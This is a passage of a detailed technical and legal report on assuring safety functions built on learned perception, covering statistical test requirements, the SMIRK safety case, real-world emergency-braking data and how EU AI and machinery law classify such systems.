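θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If ε is 1 in 10,000 and p is 1 in 1,000, an assessor who starts 90% confident needs about 830 demands to reach 95%. One who starts at 80% needs about 1,730, and one who starts at 50% needs about 3,270, slightly more than the 3,000 needed with no prior evidence. The comparison with 3,000 is approximate, because the two kinds of confidence are not quite the same. Prior evidence therefore saves a lot of testing only if it is already strong.

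Prior evidence is easiest to find for a simple interlock, like the hard-wired channel at Sizewell B. For a network, it has to come mostly from earlier tests, which have the same problems with frames, clusters and matching conditions.

### From a safety target to a network: the aircraft alert

The accuracy figures for most published detectors are not based on a tolerable accident rate. Pai instead starts from a safety target for an aircraft emergency braking system. While the aircraft taxis, a neural network checks each image from the system's camera for "No Entry" signs. The system can warn the pilots or brake by itself, but Pai analyses only the warning.

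The pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a failed warning counts as a "minor" failure, which aviation rules allow at most once in 1,000 flight hours. The safety assessment allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the learned component misses. Because an average flight passes two signs, Pai halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000.

The network has twelve images in which to find a sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), and the system must detect the sign from 85 metres away. At that speed, the aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to collect the images.

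The software confirms a sign if the network has found it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. It therefore overlooks a sign when the network misses it in seven or more. If q is the chance of a miss in each image and the images are independent, the probability of overlooking the sign is

P = Σ C(12, i) qⁱ (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. At q = 0.124, P equals the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at q = 0.1, which gives P of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses a sign in one image out of ten could thus form part of a function that misses one sign in 20,000.

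The result is sensitive to the rule for confirming a sign. Dmitriev and colleagues, whose 2024 design Pai adapts, required only five detections and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 per image. With that miss rate, the formula above gives a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ for misses in eight or more images, which is twice the target.

Next, Pai asks how many test images would show that the network meets its limit. The margin between 0.1 and 0.124 is 0.024, and half of it, 0.012, serves as the tolerance ε for error in the measured rate. A general inequality, which makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed, then gives

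n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where δ is the accepted chance that the measurement is off by more than ε. With δ = 0.001, the test needs 26,393 independent images. Pai calls this number pessimistic. With a normal approximation, about 6,800 would do.

The weak point is the assumption that the twelve images are independent, since they show the same sign from slightly different distances. Pai acknowledges that they are not independent but defends using the assumption to set requirements, not to verify them. Developers must therefore test the finished component on realistic sequences.

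That condition is essential because a network could find nine out of ten signs in every image of them and never find the tenth, perhaps because it is faded. The network would miss 10% of images, as permitted, but also 10% of signs, which is 500 times the target. Testing on separate images would not expose this, however many were used. The developers would have to test complete approaches to different signs, and by the rule of three they would need 15,000 without a miss.

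The derivation also leaves out false alarms and presents requirements without testing a network against them. It is useful because it connects the accident target to the network step by step, so a critic can see which step is doubtful, which most other targets for learned detectors don't allow.

### SMIRK, a complete safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Companies rarely publish their safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full one for the learned part of SMIRK, a demonstrator that brakes a car for pedestrians on rural roads. The software, the safety case and 185 gigabytes of labelled images are public. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, and its makers warn against ever installing it in a real vehicle.

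SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When an object is less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network uses the camera image to check whether it is a pedestrian. The car brakes with full force if the network detects a pedestrian and a further check shows that the input resembles the training data.

The team identified two hazards. Missing a pedestrian could easily be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Braking for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking") can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The input check addresses ghost braking by keeping the car from braking when an input looks unfamiliar, the reverse of a monitor that stops a robot in case of doubt. This design makes sense in a car with an attentive driver, but the check may also reject a real pedestrian in unusual clothes whom the network had recognised.

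The requirements apply to objects less than four seconds away:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% for pedestrians within 80 metres |
| Missed pedestrians | At most 7% within 50 metres |
| False positives | At most 0.1% per image within 80 metres |
| Sequences of five images | In 99% of them, no pedestrian within 80 metres missed in more than one image |
| Position | Within 50 centimetres of the true one |
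| Speed | At least 10 images per second |

The requirement for sequences is stricter than it looks. If a network missed 7% of pedestrians independently in each image, more than 4% of five-image sequences would contain at least two misses, but only 1% may. To pass, the network could miss only about 3% of pedestrians in each image. The limit on false positives is looser than it looks. The car takes 40 images in the four seconds before it reaches an animal or a traffic cone, so if errors are independent, the network could wrongly report a pedestrian in up to 4% of these encounters and still meet the limit.

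Borg and colleagues adapted these figures from earlier research on pedestrian detection rather than calculating them from a tolerable number of collisions, as Pai does for missed signs. Even if a network met every requirement, the number of pedestrians the car would hit would still be unknown.

To build the argument, the team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for safety cases about machine learning. Its steps run from the scope of the argument through the requirements, data, training and verification to the installed system, and produce 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. Reviewers from the partner organisations read the requirements and the data specification independently, then discussed all their findings in a joint meeting. The final tests of the network used images that were not used in training. To test the whole braking function, the team varied the simulated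 scenarios systematically. This covers the chosen range evenly but may miss unusual combinations where the network fails.

The team concluded that the evidence was sufficient for the very limited conditions it had chosen, though even these produced a large safety case. The simulator made it easy to generate pedestrians but hard to generate convincing examples of everything else a camera might see on a road, which weakens the evidence against ghost braking. The team also learned that the formula for choosing the best of several trained networks involves a safety decision, because it weighs missed pedestrians against false detections. Unless the whole team agrees on that weighting, the decision can go unnoticed because it looks like a technical setting.

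In 2022, the researchers planned to move SMIRK to other simulators and to physical demonstrators, and to add tests that search for dangerous scenarios. The standards they anticipated have since been published. ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies, was still a draft when they wrote and came out that year, and ISO/PAS 8800 followed in 2024. Both make it clearer what developers need to argue, but evidence about rare misses still has to come from tests.

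### Which integrity levels are defensible today

What a learned part can achieve alone depends heavily on how often people need the function. For functions needed at most once a year, IEC 61508 allows up to 1 missed demand in 10 at SIL 1 and up to 1 in 100 at SIL 2. Statistically, 30 independent demands without a miss are enough for SIL 1, and 300 are enough for SIL 2. But developers must also control systematic faults, and the established methods only partly achieve this for a Class II network. SIL 1 is therefore defensible for such a function in a narrow operating domain. SIL 2 is statistically achievable, but it depends on an assessor accepting newer methods in place of the established ones.

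Reliability is much harder to show for a robot cell that people enter every hour. To meet the SIL 1 limit, the camera can miss at most one entry in 100,000, and showing this would take 300,000 independent entries without a miss. IFA, which classed Hand Guard as an assistance system, is even stricter.

A system that combines learned and conventional stop functions can reach a much higher performance level (PL) if its rating comes from the conventional part. A light curtain rated PL e keeps that rating if a camera can only add stops, but not if the camera can override the curtain's stop signal.

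Between these cases, a designer may want to count the camera towards some of the risk reduction, for example to justify a simpler interlock. IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in process plants, allows an ordinary control system that does not meet the standard to count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk. A similar cap would suit a learned component, because about 30 demands without a failure are enough to support a claim of tenfold reduction.

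Those demands must, however, be cases in which the interlock has failed to detect somebody, because the tests have to show how often the camera catches the people the interlock misses. If the interlock misses 1 person in 10,000, collecting 30 such cases in normal operation would take 300,000 entries. Developers can get these cases faster by staging them, for instance by sending people in black clothing past a laser scanner in poor light, or by disconnecting the interlock during a test with dummies.

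## What does the record of automatic emergency braking show?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has the best-documented real-world record of any safety function that uses learned perception. It is standard on almost all new light vehicles in the United States, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* (2026). Police records of crashes that AEB should prevent provide evidence of failures to brake, and complaints to regulators provide evidence of unnecessary braking.

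### How the braking works and which parts are learned

Radar, a camera or both track the objects ahead. Software divides the distance to an object by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and when little time is left, the car warns the driver and then brakes. To avoid a stationary obstacle, a car travelling at speed v with braking deceleration a must brake fully when the time to collision is still at least

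t = v / (2a)

To stop before a stationary obstacle, a car that brakes at 9 metres per second squared must start braking when it is 0.8 seconds away at 50 km/h, or 1.5 seconds away at 100 km/h. Swerving takes about the same time at any speed. Moving 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes 0.9 seconds. At 50 km/h, the software can therefore wait until the driver can no longer swerve. At 100 km/h, it has to brake while a driver who plans to steer around the obstacle still has more than half a second to start steering. Even with perfect sensors, it is therefore hard to combine good performance at high speed with few unnecessary stops.

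Older systems rely mostly on radar and fixed rules. Radar measures distance and speed well but shape poorly, and an overhead sign or a metal plate can return an echo much like a stopped car's. Designers therefore often made the software disregard stationary objects. Cameras made it easier to tell objects apart, and developers now commonly train neural networks to find cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The software that turns a predicted collision into a brake command usually still follows fixed rules.

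Crash statistics mix these generations, so they are only indirect evidence about learned perception. Pedestrian braking comes closest to testing learned perception, because it depends more on recognising the object.

### Half as many rear-end collisions

The largest studies come from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and US government bodies. The non-profit MITRE runs it and analyses the data. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reported that AEB cuts rear-end crashes by about half. A successor study, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), used the same data to study injuries.

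Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million cars from model years 2015 to 2023. The analysts matched these with police reports from 16 states and found 7.7 million of the cars in crashes. They did not know how far each car had driven, so they could not simply compare crashes per mile. Instead they used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which estimates how much cars are on the road from crashes that the safety function should not affect. For AEB, these control crashes are the ones in which somebody hits the car from behind:

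odds ratio = (striking / struck, with AEB) ÷ (striking / struck, without AEB)

Suppose cars without AEB hit the car in front 1,000 times and get hit from behind 1,000 times, while cars with AEB hit the car in front 500 times and also get hit from behind 1,000 times. The odds ratio is 0.5, which PARTS would report as a 50% reduction. The analysts also adjusted for the driver's age and sex, alcohol, weather, light, speed limit, type of car and other factors.

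| Crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval | Crashes of equipped cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, all | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% | 115,223 |
| Rear-end, moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% | 8,375 |
| Rear-end, serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% | 1,064 |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and similar, any injury | 8.5% | 3.6–13.2% | 4,173 |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and similar, serious or fatal injury | 10.0% | 1.5–17.8% | 1,268 |

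If the 49.1% figure is right, the equipped cars would have caused about 226,000 rear-end crashes in these 16 states without AEB, so AEB prevented roughly 111,000. The reduction in all rear-end crashes grew from 45.5% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% for 2021 to 2023. The reduction is smaller for serious and fatal crashes, perhaps because these more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers.

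### What could distort the comparison

Cars with AEB tend to be newer, and newer cars crash less for other reasons too. By model year 2020, few cars without AEB remained for comparison, so for later years the analysts assumed that the 2015 to 2019 trend among unequipped cars had continued, and subtracted it. The result for the newest cars depends on that assumption.

PARTS knew which cars left the factory with AEB, but not whether drivers had switched it off. The figures therefore measure the effect of fitting AEB, which is probably a little smaller than the effect of AEB that is always on. Drivers who chose AEB when it was optional may also have been more careful than others.

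The control crashes are a less obvious problem. A car that brakes for nothing is more likely to be hit from behind, and the method counts such crashes as a sign of more driving, so false braking would make AEB look more effective than it is. If it raised the number of rear impacts by 5%, the true reduction in rear-end crashes would be only slightly smaller, at 46.6% instead of 49.1%. But the reduction for pedestrians would fall from 8.5% to 3.9%, and a 9.3% rise in rear impacts would explain all of it. PARTS supports its use of these control crashes by citing a separate analysis based on mileage, which is a suitable check because miles driven do not depend on how often a car is hit.

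### Pedestrians, darkness and reflective clothing

IIHS's earlier *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports a much larger benefit for pedestrians. Cars with pedestrian AEB had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer with injuries. The study examined nearly 1,500 crashes, compared with more than 17,000 in the PARTS analysis. The two studies also covered different cars, and PARTS counted cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs as well as pedestrians. These differences may explain part of the gap, but nobody has shown that they explain all of it. Pedestrian AEB seems to prevent between a tenth and a quarter of these crashes.

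IIHS found no difference between cars with and without pedestrian AEB on unlit roads at night. This is a serious gap, because about three quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark. PARTS found no significant effect of lighting on pedestrian AEB, but warns that it may have had too few crashes to detect one.

IIHS then tested whether a pedestrian's clothing makes a difference. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) describes how researchers drove three cars at night towards an adult dummy crossing the road. The cars were 2023 models of the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester, according to Autobody News' *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention*. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with reflective strips, or a highly reflective jacket. The Honda and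 the Mazda hit it in more than four fifths of the runs, while the Subaru avoided it in all but one.

Reflective clothing made some of the results worse. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, calling it "untenable" that protective clothing may make people harder for the technology to recognise. Tests of three models cannot show how common the problem is, but the Subaru's result shows that it is avoidable. The result does not show why, but the Subaru's two cameras measure distance by comparing their views, which may help it notice an obstacle even when the obstacle does not look like a person.

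AEB prevents fewer pedestrian crashes than rear-end crashes, but learned perception may not be the reason. Pedestrians are smaller than cars and may step into the road only a second before a car reaches them, too late for any system to stop it. Radar with fixed rules would probably do worse, so for most cars the realistic alternative to learned perception was no pedestrian braking.

### When cars brake for nothing

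NHTSA has investigated several carmakers over false braking. In September 2019, it opened an investigation into about 554,000 Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 and 2018, after 843 reports that included 14 crashes and five injuries. Nissan had linked the false braking to certain railway crossings, bridges and low-hanging traffic lights, and offered new software. Such errors are typical of radar, and engineers can trace their physical cause.

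In February 2022, NHTSA opened a similar investigation into 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs. The agency had received 278 complaints by then, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. In April 2024, it moved the case to the next stage and widened it to about three million cars. Honda suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits.

NHTSA opened its Tesla investigation in the same month as Honda's and closed it in July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). TMTPost's *美国结束了针对69.5万辆特斯拉汽车因意外制动问题而展开的2022年调查* (2026) adds that Tesla released a software update in early 2022, and that reports fell from 300 at the start of the investigation to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three so far in 2026. The cars stayed in their lanes, and the gap to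 the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision. Many of the complaints concerned braking under cruise control, so not all of them are evidence about emergency braking.

A smaller Tesla recall shows how a fault can trigger braking by disrupting a learned component. In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after an update to its test version of "Full Self-Driving" introduced a fault in all of them at once. A communication error between two chips made the neural networks that process video run irregularly. The networks then misjudged the speed of other vehicles, which could trigger false warnings and emergency braking. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries and corrected the fault within days through another update.

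By a rough calculation, false braking would have to cause more than ten times as many crashes as people reported before it cancelled the benefit of AEB. The 111,000 prevented crashes are at least 113 for every 100,000 cars with AEB, since not all of the 98 million cars in the PARTS data had it. The 14 crashes reported for the Nissans are 2.5 for every 100,000. The calculation allows for the longer period of the PARTS data, which cover up to eight years, compared with about two and a half for the Nissans.

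Under-reporting on that scale is possible because many drivers never complain to a regulator, and after a rear-end collision the police usually blame the driver behind without asking why the car in front braked. But the estimate of the benefit is also cautious, since it leaves out 34 states and includes many cars without AEB in its denominator. The benefit very probably exceeds the harm for rear-end crashes, but the margin is much thinner for pedestrian braking alone, which by the same method prevented only about 390 injury crashes in the data. However, a crash with a pedestrian is usually far more serious than a minor collision between cars.

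### Rules that test both kinds of error

A rule that tests only whether cars brake when needed would favor cars that brake too readily. The US safety standard FMVSS 127 and the international UN Regulation 152 therefore also cover false braking.

| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead | No contact at up to 80 km/h, or up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes, but too weakly | No contact at up to 40 km/h; at 60 km/h, impact at no more than 35 km/h |
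| Pedestrians | No contact at up to 65 km/h, depending on the scenario; some tests in darkness | Crossing pedestrian at up to 60 km/h, in daylight |
| False braking | A steel plate on the road and a gap between two parked cars, both at 80 km/h | The maker must show that the design avoids it, in scenarios such as a car ahead turning off |

The American rule, FMVSS 127, is much stricter about collisions. It requires complete avoidance, while Regulation 152 accepts a large reduction in harm, such as an impact at 35 km/h instead of 60, which has only a third of the energy. FMVSS 127 also requires the system to work at speeds above those of the track tests, up to 90 miles per hour (145 km/h) for vehicles ahead and 45 (72 km/h) for pedestrians, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

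The two American tests for false braking use a steel plate and parked cars, and the car must not slow by more than 0.25 g beyond any braking by the driver. The plate is a good choice because it gives a strong radar echo, and the parked cars test whether the software correctly identifies which objects are in the car's path. But these tests do little to establish how often a car brakes falsely in ordinary traffic. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one false activation in 100,000 kilometres would take 300,000 kilometres of varied driving without one. Neither test includes a shadow or a picture of a person on the back of a van, which may confuse a camera more than a radar. The scenarios in Regulation 152 are more varied, but the regulation relies heavily on the manufacturer's own evidence.

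Carmakers object that to avoid every collision in the American tests, cars would have to brake earlier than other drivers expect, causing more rear-end crashes. The stopping times calculated above lend this objection some support at high speeds. Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by a US law firm, reports that a court challenge to the rule has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews it. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) had clarified the warning signals and corrected one of the pedestrian tests, but denied the industry's other requests.

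Large carmakers still have to comply by 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to 1 September 2031. In its preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency has also asked for data on false braking and its dangers. A road-safety group, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, calls the delay unnecessary and notes that the same government is speeding up the approval of driverless cars, which also need automatic braking. A delay may reduce false braking in future cars, but more pedestrians would have to rely on today's braking performance at night.

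The European Union has required all new cars to have automatic emergency braking for vehicles ahead since July 2024, and for pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026.

### An aircraft system that puts "do no harm" first

The US Air Force chose a different balance for its automatic ground collision avoidance system, which it began installing in F-16 fighters in 2014. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from high acceleration. The system continuously calculates the path an automatic recovery would take and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the recovery would only just clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. The pilot can override it.

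Its designers ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the way of the mission second, and preventing collisions third. The system therefore acts at the last moment, when an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. If its data look unreliable, it stays passive. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and needless alarms from earlier warning systems had annoyed them, so they would soon have switched off a system that interfered with normal flying.

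By 2019, the Air Force credited its automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft, and the number of pilots has since passed ten. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled his aircraft out of a steep dive. These counts need no control group, because the flight recorder shows where the aircraft was heading and whether the pilot or the system pulled it up. With AEB, by contrast, investigators rarely know whether the driver would have braked in time anyway.

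None of this depends on machine learning. The system needs its own position and speed and a good map, and it doesn't have to detect obstacles that appear suddenly, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. Its success is therefore not evidence that a learned detector can be equally reliable. It does show that engineers can limit unnecessary interventions from the start and still save lives, provided they can predict precisely when an intervention becomes necessary. Uber's one-second pause was also meant to avoid false alarms, but it delayed braking until after braking had become necessary.

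### What carries over to factories

The closest industrial equivalent of AEB is a camera that slows a forklift when someone is in its path. In both cases the AI supports a driver who remains responsible, so a system that prevents only a quarter of collisions is still worth having if it causes little harm. A camera that replaces a light curtain in a robot cell needs to be far more reliable, because one that only halved injuries would have failed half the times it was needed.

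The priorities of the aircraft system do not suit such a cell either. Like SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian brake, that system does nothing when the danger is uncertain, because somebody alert is usually in control. A camera that is a worker's only protection has to stop the robot in that case, which is usually safe because nothing is following close behind the robot. A forklift is somewhere in between, since hard braking can throw off its load.

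The clothing tests are relevant to warehouses and construction sites because many of them require reflective jackets, and most detectors there also use cameras, often in poor light. A buyer can test a detector by dressing a dummy in the site's own jackets and driving towards it after dark. This takes an evening and may reveal a detection problem missing from the data sheet.

Measuring the cameras' effect on injuries will be much harder than it was for cars. Suppose that one forklift in 1,000 injures a pedestrian each year. If cameras halved this rate, researchers would need to follow about 49,000 forklifts with cameras and 49,000 without for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If cameras prevented only 8.5% of injuries, as PARTS found for pedestrian AEB, researchers would need about two million forklifts in each group. No single company has that many, so manufacturers,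 insurers and accident authorities would have to pool their records, as the carmakers did.

They could also apply the same method to a camera that covers only the area behind a forklift. The camera should prevent collisions in reverse but not those while driving forwards, so the forward collisions can serve as the control. Counting near misses and damaged racks as well as injuries would supply more events, though the camera may not prevent rack damage and injuries to the same degree. The records would also need to note every unnecessary stop and what was in the camera's image at the time, because no regulator collects complaints from factory workers whose work is interrupted.

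## How does European law treat AI that exists to reduce risk?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its most detailed duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component of the product (or is itself a regulated product) and EU law requires the product to undergo third-party conformity assessment, a check by an independent organisation before sale. A camera system that makes a robot cell safer can meet both conditions, because neither depends on whether the AI adds risk.

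### Two routes to "safety component"

A part is a safety component if the provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. It is also a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, whatever the provider intended. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contain examples of both.

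| AI system | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Camera system that detects a person in a robot cell and stops or slows the robot | Purpose | Its purpose is to prevent injury |
| Monitor that measures gas concentrations and commands a shutdown | Purpose | Its purpose is to prevent an explosion |
| Software that times lift doors and detects obstacles | Consequence | Its purpose may be efficient operation, but a malfunction can injure passengers |
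| Software that makes a household gas appliance burn efficiently | Consequence | In some designs, a malfunction could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion |

The Commission would determine the purpose from the instructions, technical documentation and advertising. A manufacturer that advertises a camera as a way to prevent accidents would therefore find it hard to claim later that the camera was only a convenience.

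The purpose route also covers AI that does not itself command the stop. The Commission includes AI that supervises another safety function, so a learned runtime monitor would be a safety component. AI that detects wear counts if neglected maintenance could injure somebody. For example, a program that predicts when a robot's brakes need replacing might qualify, since worn brakes lengthen the stopping distance.

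Under the consequence route, the Commission counts false positives as failures, along with missed detections, delays and drift. The risk of an unnecessary stop can therefore make an AI system a safety component, but only if the stop would endanger someone rather than just cause inconvenience or financial loss. A system that could make a car brake hard for a shadow on a motorway would qualify, as would one that could make a humanoid robot fall mid-step because of a false alarm. An unnecessary stop by a fixed robot arm usually only wastes time, so it usually wouldn't meet this test.

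The two routes give different results for a camera that can only add stops to those of a light curtain. The Commission describes endangerment as an increase in hazard, and if the camera misses somebody, the light curtain's protection is unchanged. The camera would therefore probably not be a safety component if only the consequences of its failure counted, but its purpose makes it one, just like a camera that replaces the light curtain.

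### Which stop functions need outside assessment

For machines, the second condition depends on two lists, Part A and Part B, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) explain how the lists work. The manufacturer of a Part A product must always involve a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The manufacturer of a Part B product may declare conformity itself if it fully applies harmonised standards (European standards officially recognised as a way to comply) that cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise it also needs a notified body.

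Under the draft guidelines, products on either list meet the second condition, even if the manufacturer chooses to declare conformity itself. Part B includes hand-fed circular saws and protective devices that detect people. Ordinary forklifts and industrial robots are on neither list, which leads to some surprising differences in how machines are treated.

| AI stop function | List | High-risk? |
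|---|---|---|
| Camera sold separately as a protective device for robot cells | Part B | Yes |
| Altendorf's Hand Guard | The saw is in Part B | Probably yes |
| Braking system that a manufacturer builds into an ordinary forklift | Neither, unless the system is "self-evolving" | Probably not |
| Safeguard that goes on learning after sale | Part A | Yes |

Calling a camera an "assistance system" can also indirectly affect the result. The AI Act defines "safety component" separately from machinery law, so a reversing camera for an excavator can have a safety purpose under the Act even though the German test principle GS-BAU-70 does not count such cameras as safety components under the Machinery Directive. But if machinery law does not treat the camera as a safety component and the excavator is on neither list, nobody has to assess the camera independently, so it fails the second condition.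 Hand Guard differs because the saw itself is on the list, whatever IFA calls the cameras.

### Does a frozen network count as "self-evolving"?

Part A of the Machinery Regulation contains six categories, according to the European Parliament. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Another is machines with such systems built in. For these machines, the notified body assesses only the built-in system, as the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) make clear.

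A network that keeps learning while it guards a robot is clearly self-evolving. Most safety products instead contain a frozen network, which no longer learns, and the wording does not make clear whether that also counts as self-evolving. The answer determines, for example, whether a forklift's person detector falls under Part A or is on neither list.

The testing company Intertek (2025) favours a broad reading, based on what the system can do rather than when it learns. Its shorter article, *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, concludes that pre-trained models may fall under the rule if they show adaptive behaviour during operation. It remains unclear whether this includes a person detector that always gives the same output for the same image. Intertek sells assessments, so a broad reading suits its business.

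Another passage of the regulation points to a narrower reading. As quoted by the compliance consultancy IBF Solutions, it requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the self-evolving behaviour. That describes a product meant to change after it is sold, which a frozen network is not.

The law's history supports both sides. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021), which accompanied the original proposal, raised a concern about whether manufacturers can fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale. A frozen network raises this concern too, since its developers cannot list everything it will fail to recognise. But the lawmakers chose the word "self-evolving", and fixed parameters do not evolve in any ordinary sense. The narrow reading is therefore more convincing,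 and a frozen network is probably outside Part A. A manufacturer who relies on this takes a legal risk, because there appears to be no official answer yet. The Commission's expert group is drafting a non-binding guide to the regulation, and IBF Solutions reports that one subgroup is dealing with AI-powered safety functions.

Software updates make the distinction less clear. If a manufacturer retrains a network every month on images from customers' factories and sends out the result automatically, the product changes over time even though each version is frozen. A worker in the cell may find this hard to distinguish from a network that learns on the spot, but the manufacturer can test each version before releasing it.

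### What lawmakers changed in July 2026

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in products were due to apply from August 2027. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 August 2028. It also changed the definition of a safety component and moved machinery to a different part of the Act.

The amendment keeps both routes in the Article 3(14) definition and adds a definition of "safety function" that depends on what the component is intended for. The draft guidelines already explained the term this way, so the result for a camera that stops a robot does not change.

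Three new paragraphs in Article 6 clarify which AI systems count as high-risk. Under paragraph 1a, an AI system is not a safety component if it is used only for "non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Paragraph 1b makes an exception for systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. Under paragraph 1c, products that need third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with radio signals, no longer meet the second condition. A camera therefore does not become high-risk merely because an outside body has to check its wireless link.

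The reference to user assistance does not exempt every camera sold as an assistance system, because a system that detects people in order to prevent injuries is assisting with safety. Paragraph 1b mentions health and safety but, unlike the main definition, not property. Software that optimises a furnace and could ruin it without hurting anyone may therefore no longer fall into the category.

Recital 7, part of the explanatory introduction, fits less well with the purpose route because it would limit the category to AI systems that could have an adverse effect on people or property. The manufacturer of a camera that can only add stops might argue that its product has no such effect. That argument is unlikely to succeed, because the same recital repeats that a preventive purpose is enough for a safety function, and a recital cannot override the articles of a law.

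The draft guidelines still quote the old definition. The European Commission published them for consultation on 19 May 2026, after negotiators agreed on the Omnibus but before it became law. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The robot-cell and gas examples should remain valid, since both systems also qualify by purpose under the new wording.

The larger change for manufacturers is that the Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists EU product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. Almost none of the Act applies to products in Section B, and lawmakers or the Commission have to write corresponding requirements into the law for each sector. As a result, similar stop functions are now regulated differently depending on the product.

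| Stop function | Product law | Section | Source of the AI requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera that stops a robot | Machinery Regulation | B, previously A | New machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Gas monitor that shuts down equipment | Law on equipment for explosive atmospheres | A | AI Act, from 2 August 2028 |
| System that shuts down a vessel before its pressure runs away | Law on pressure equipment | A | AI Act, from 2 August 2028 |
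| Automatic emergency braking in a car | Vehicle approval law | B | Future vehicle rules, with no fixed date |

The move was a late addition to the negotiations and remained contentious for a long time, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

### What binds a machine maker until August 2028

Manufacturers of machines with AI safeguards must comply with the Machinery Directive until 19 January 2027 and with the Machinery Regulation from 20 January. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by a French occupational risk body, stresses that the Regulation's essential health and safety requirements apply in full even though harmonised standards on AI are not yet available. Manufacturers must therefore assess and reduce the risk that a camera will miss somebody, whether or not a special rule on AI exists.

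The Machinery Regulation also imposes some duties specific to AI. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space, and their safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. These duties do not apply to a frozen network if it does not count as self-evolving.

Until a suitable standard exists, the manufacturer of an AI-based protective device in Part B will probably have to go to a notified body. The Commission has had about 670 existing machinery standards reviewed and will restrict their use where they do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. Old certificates remain valid until they expire, but the manufacturer needs a supplementary certificate for any new AI requirements that apply to the product. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical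 standards in the meantime and to take account of the state of science and technology, because they may otherwise be liable for damage.

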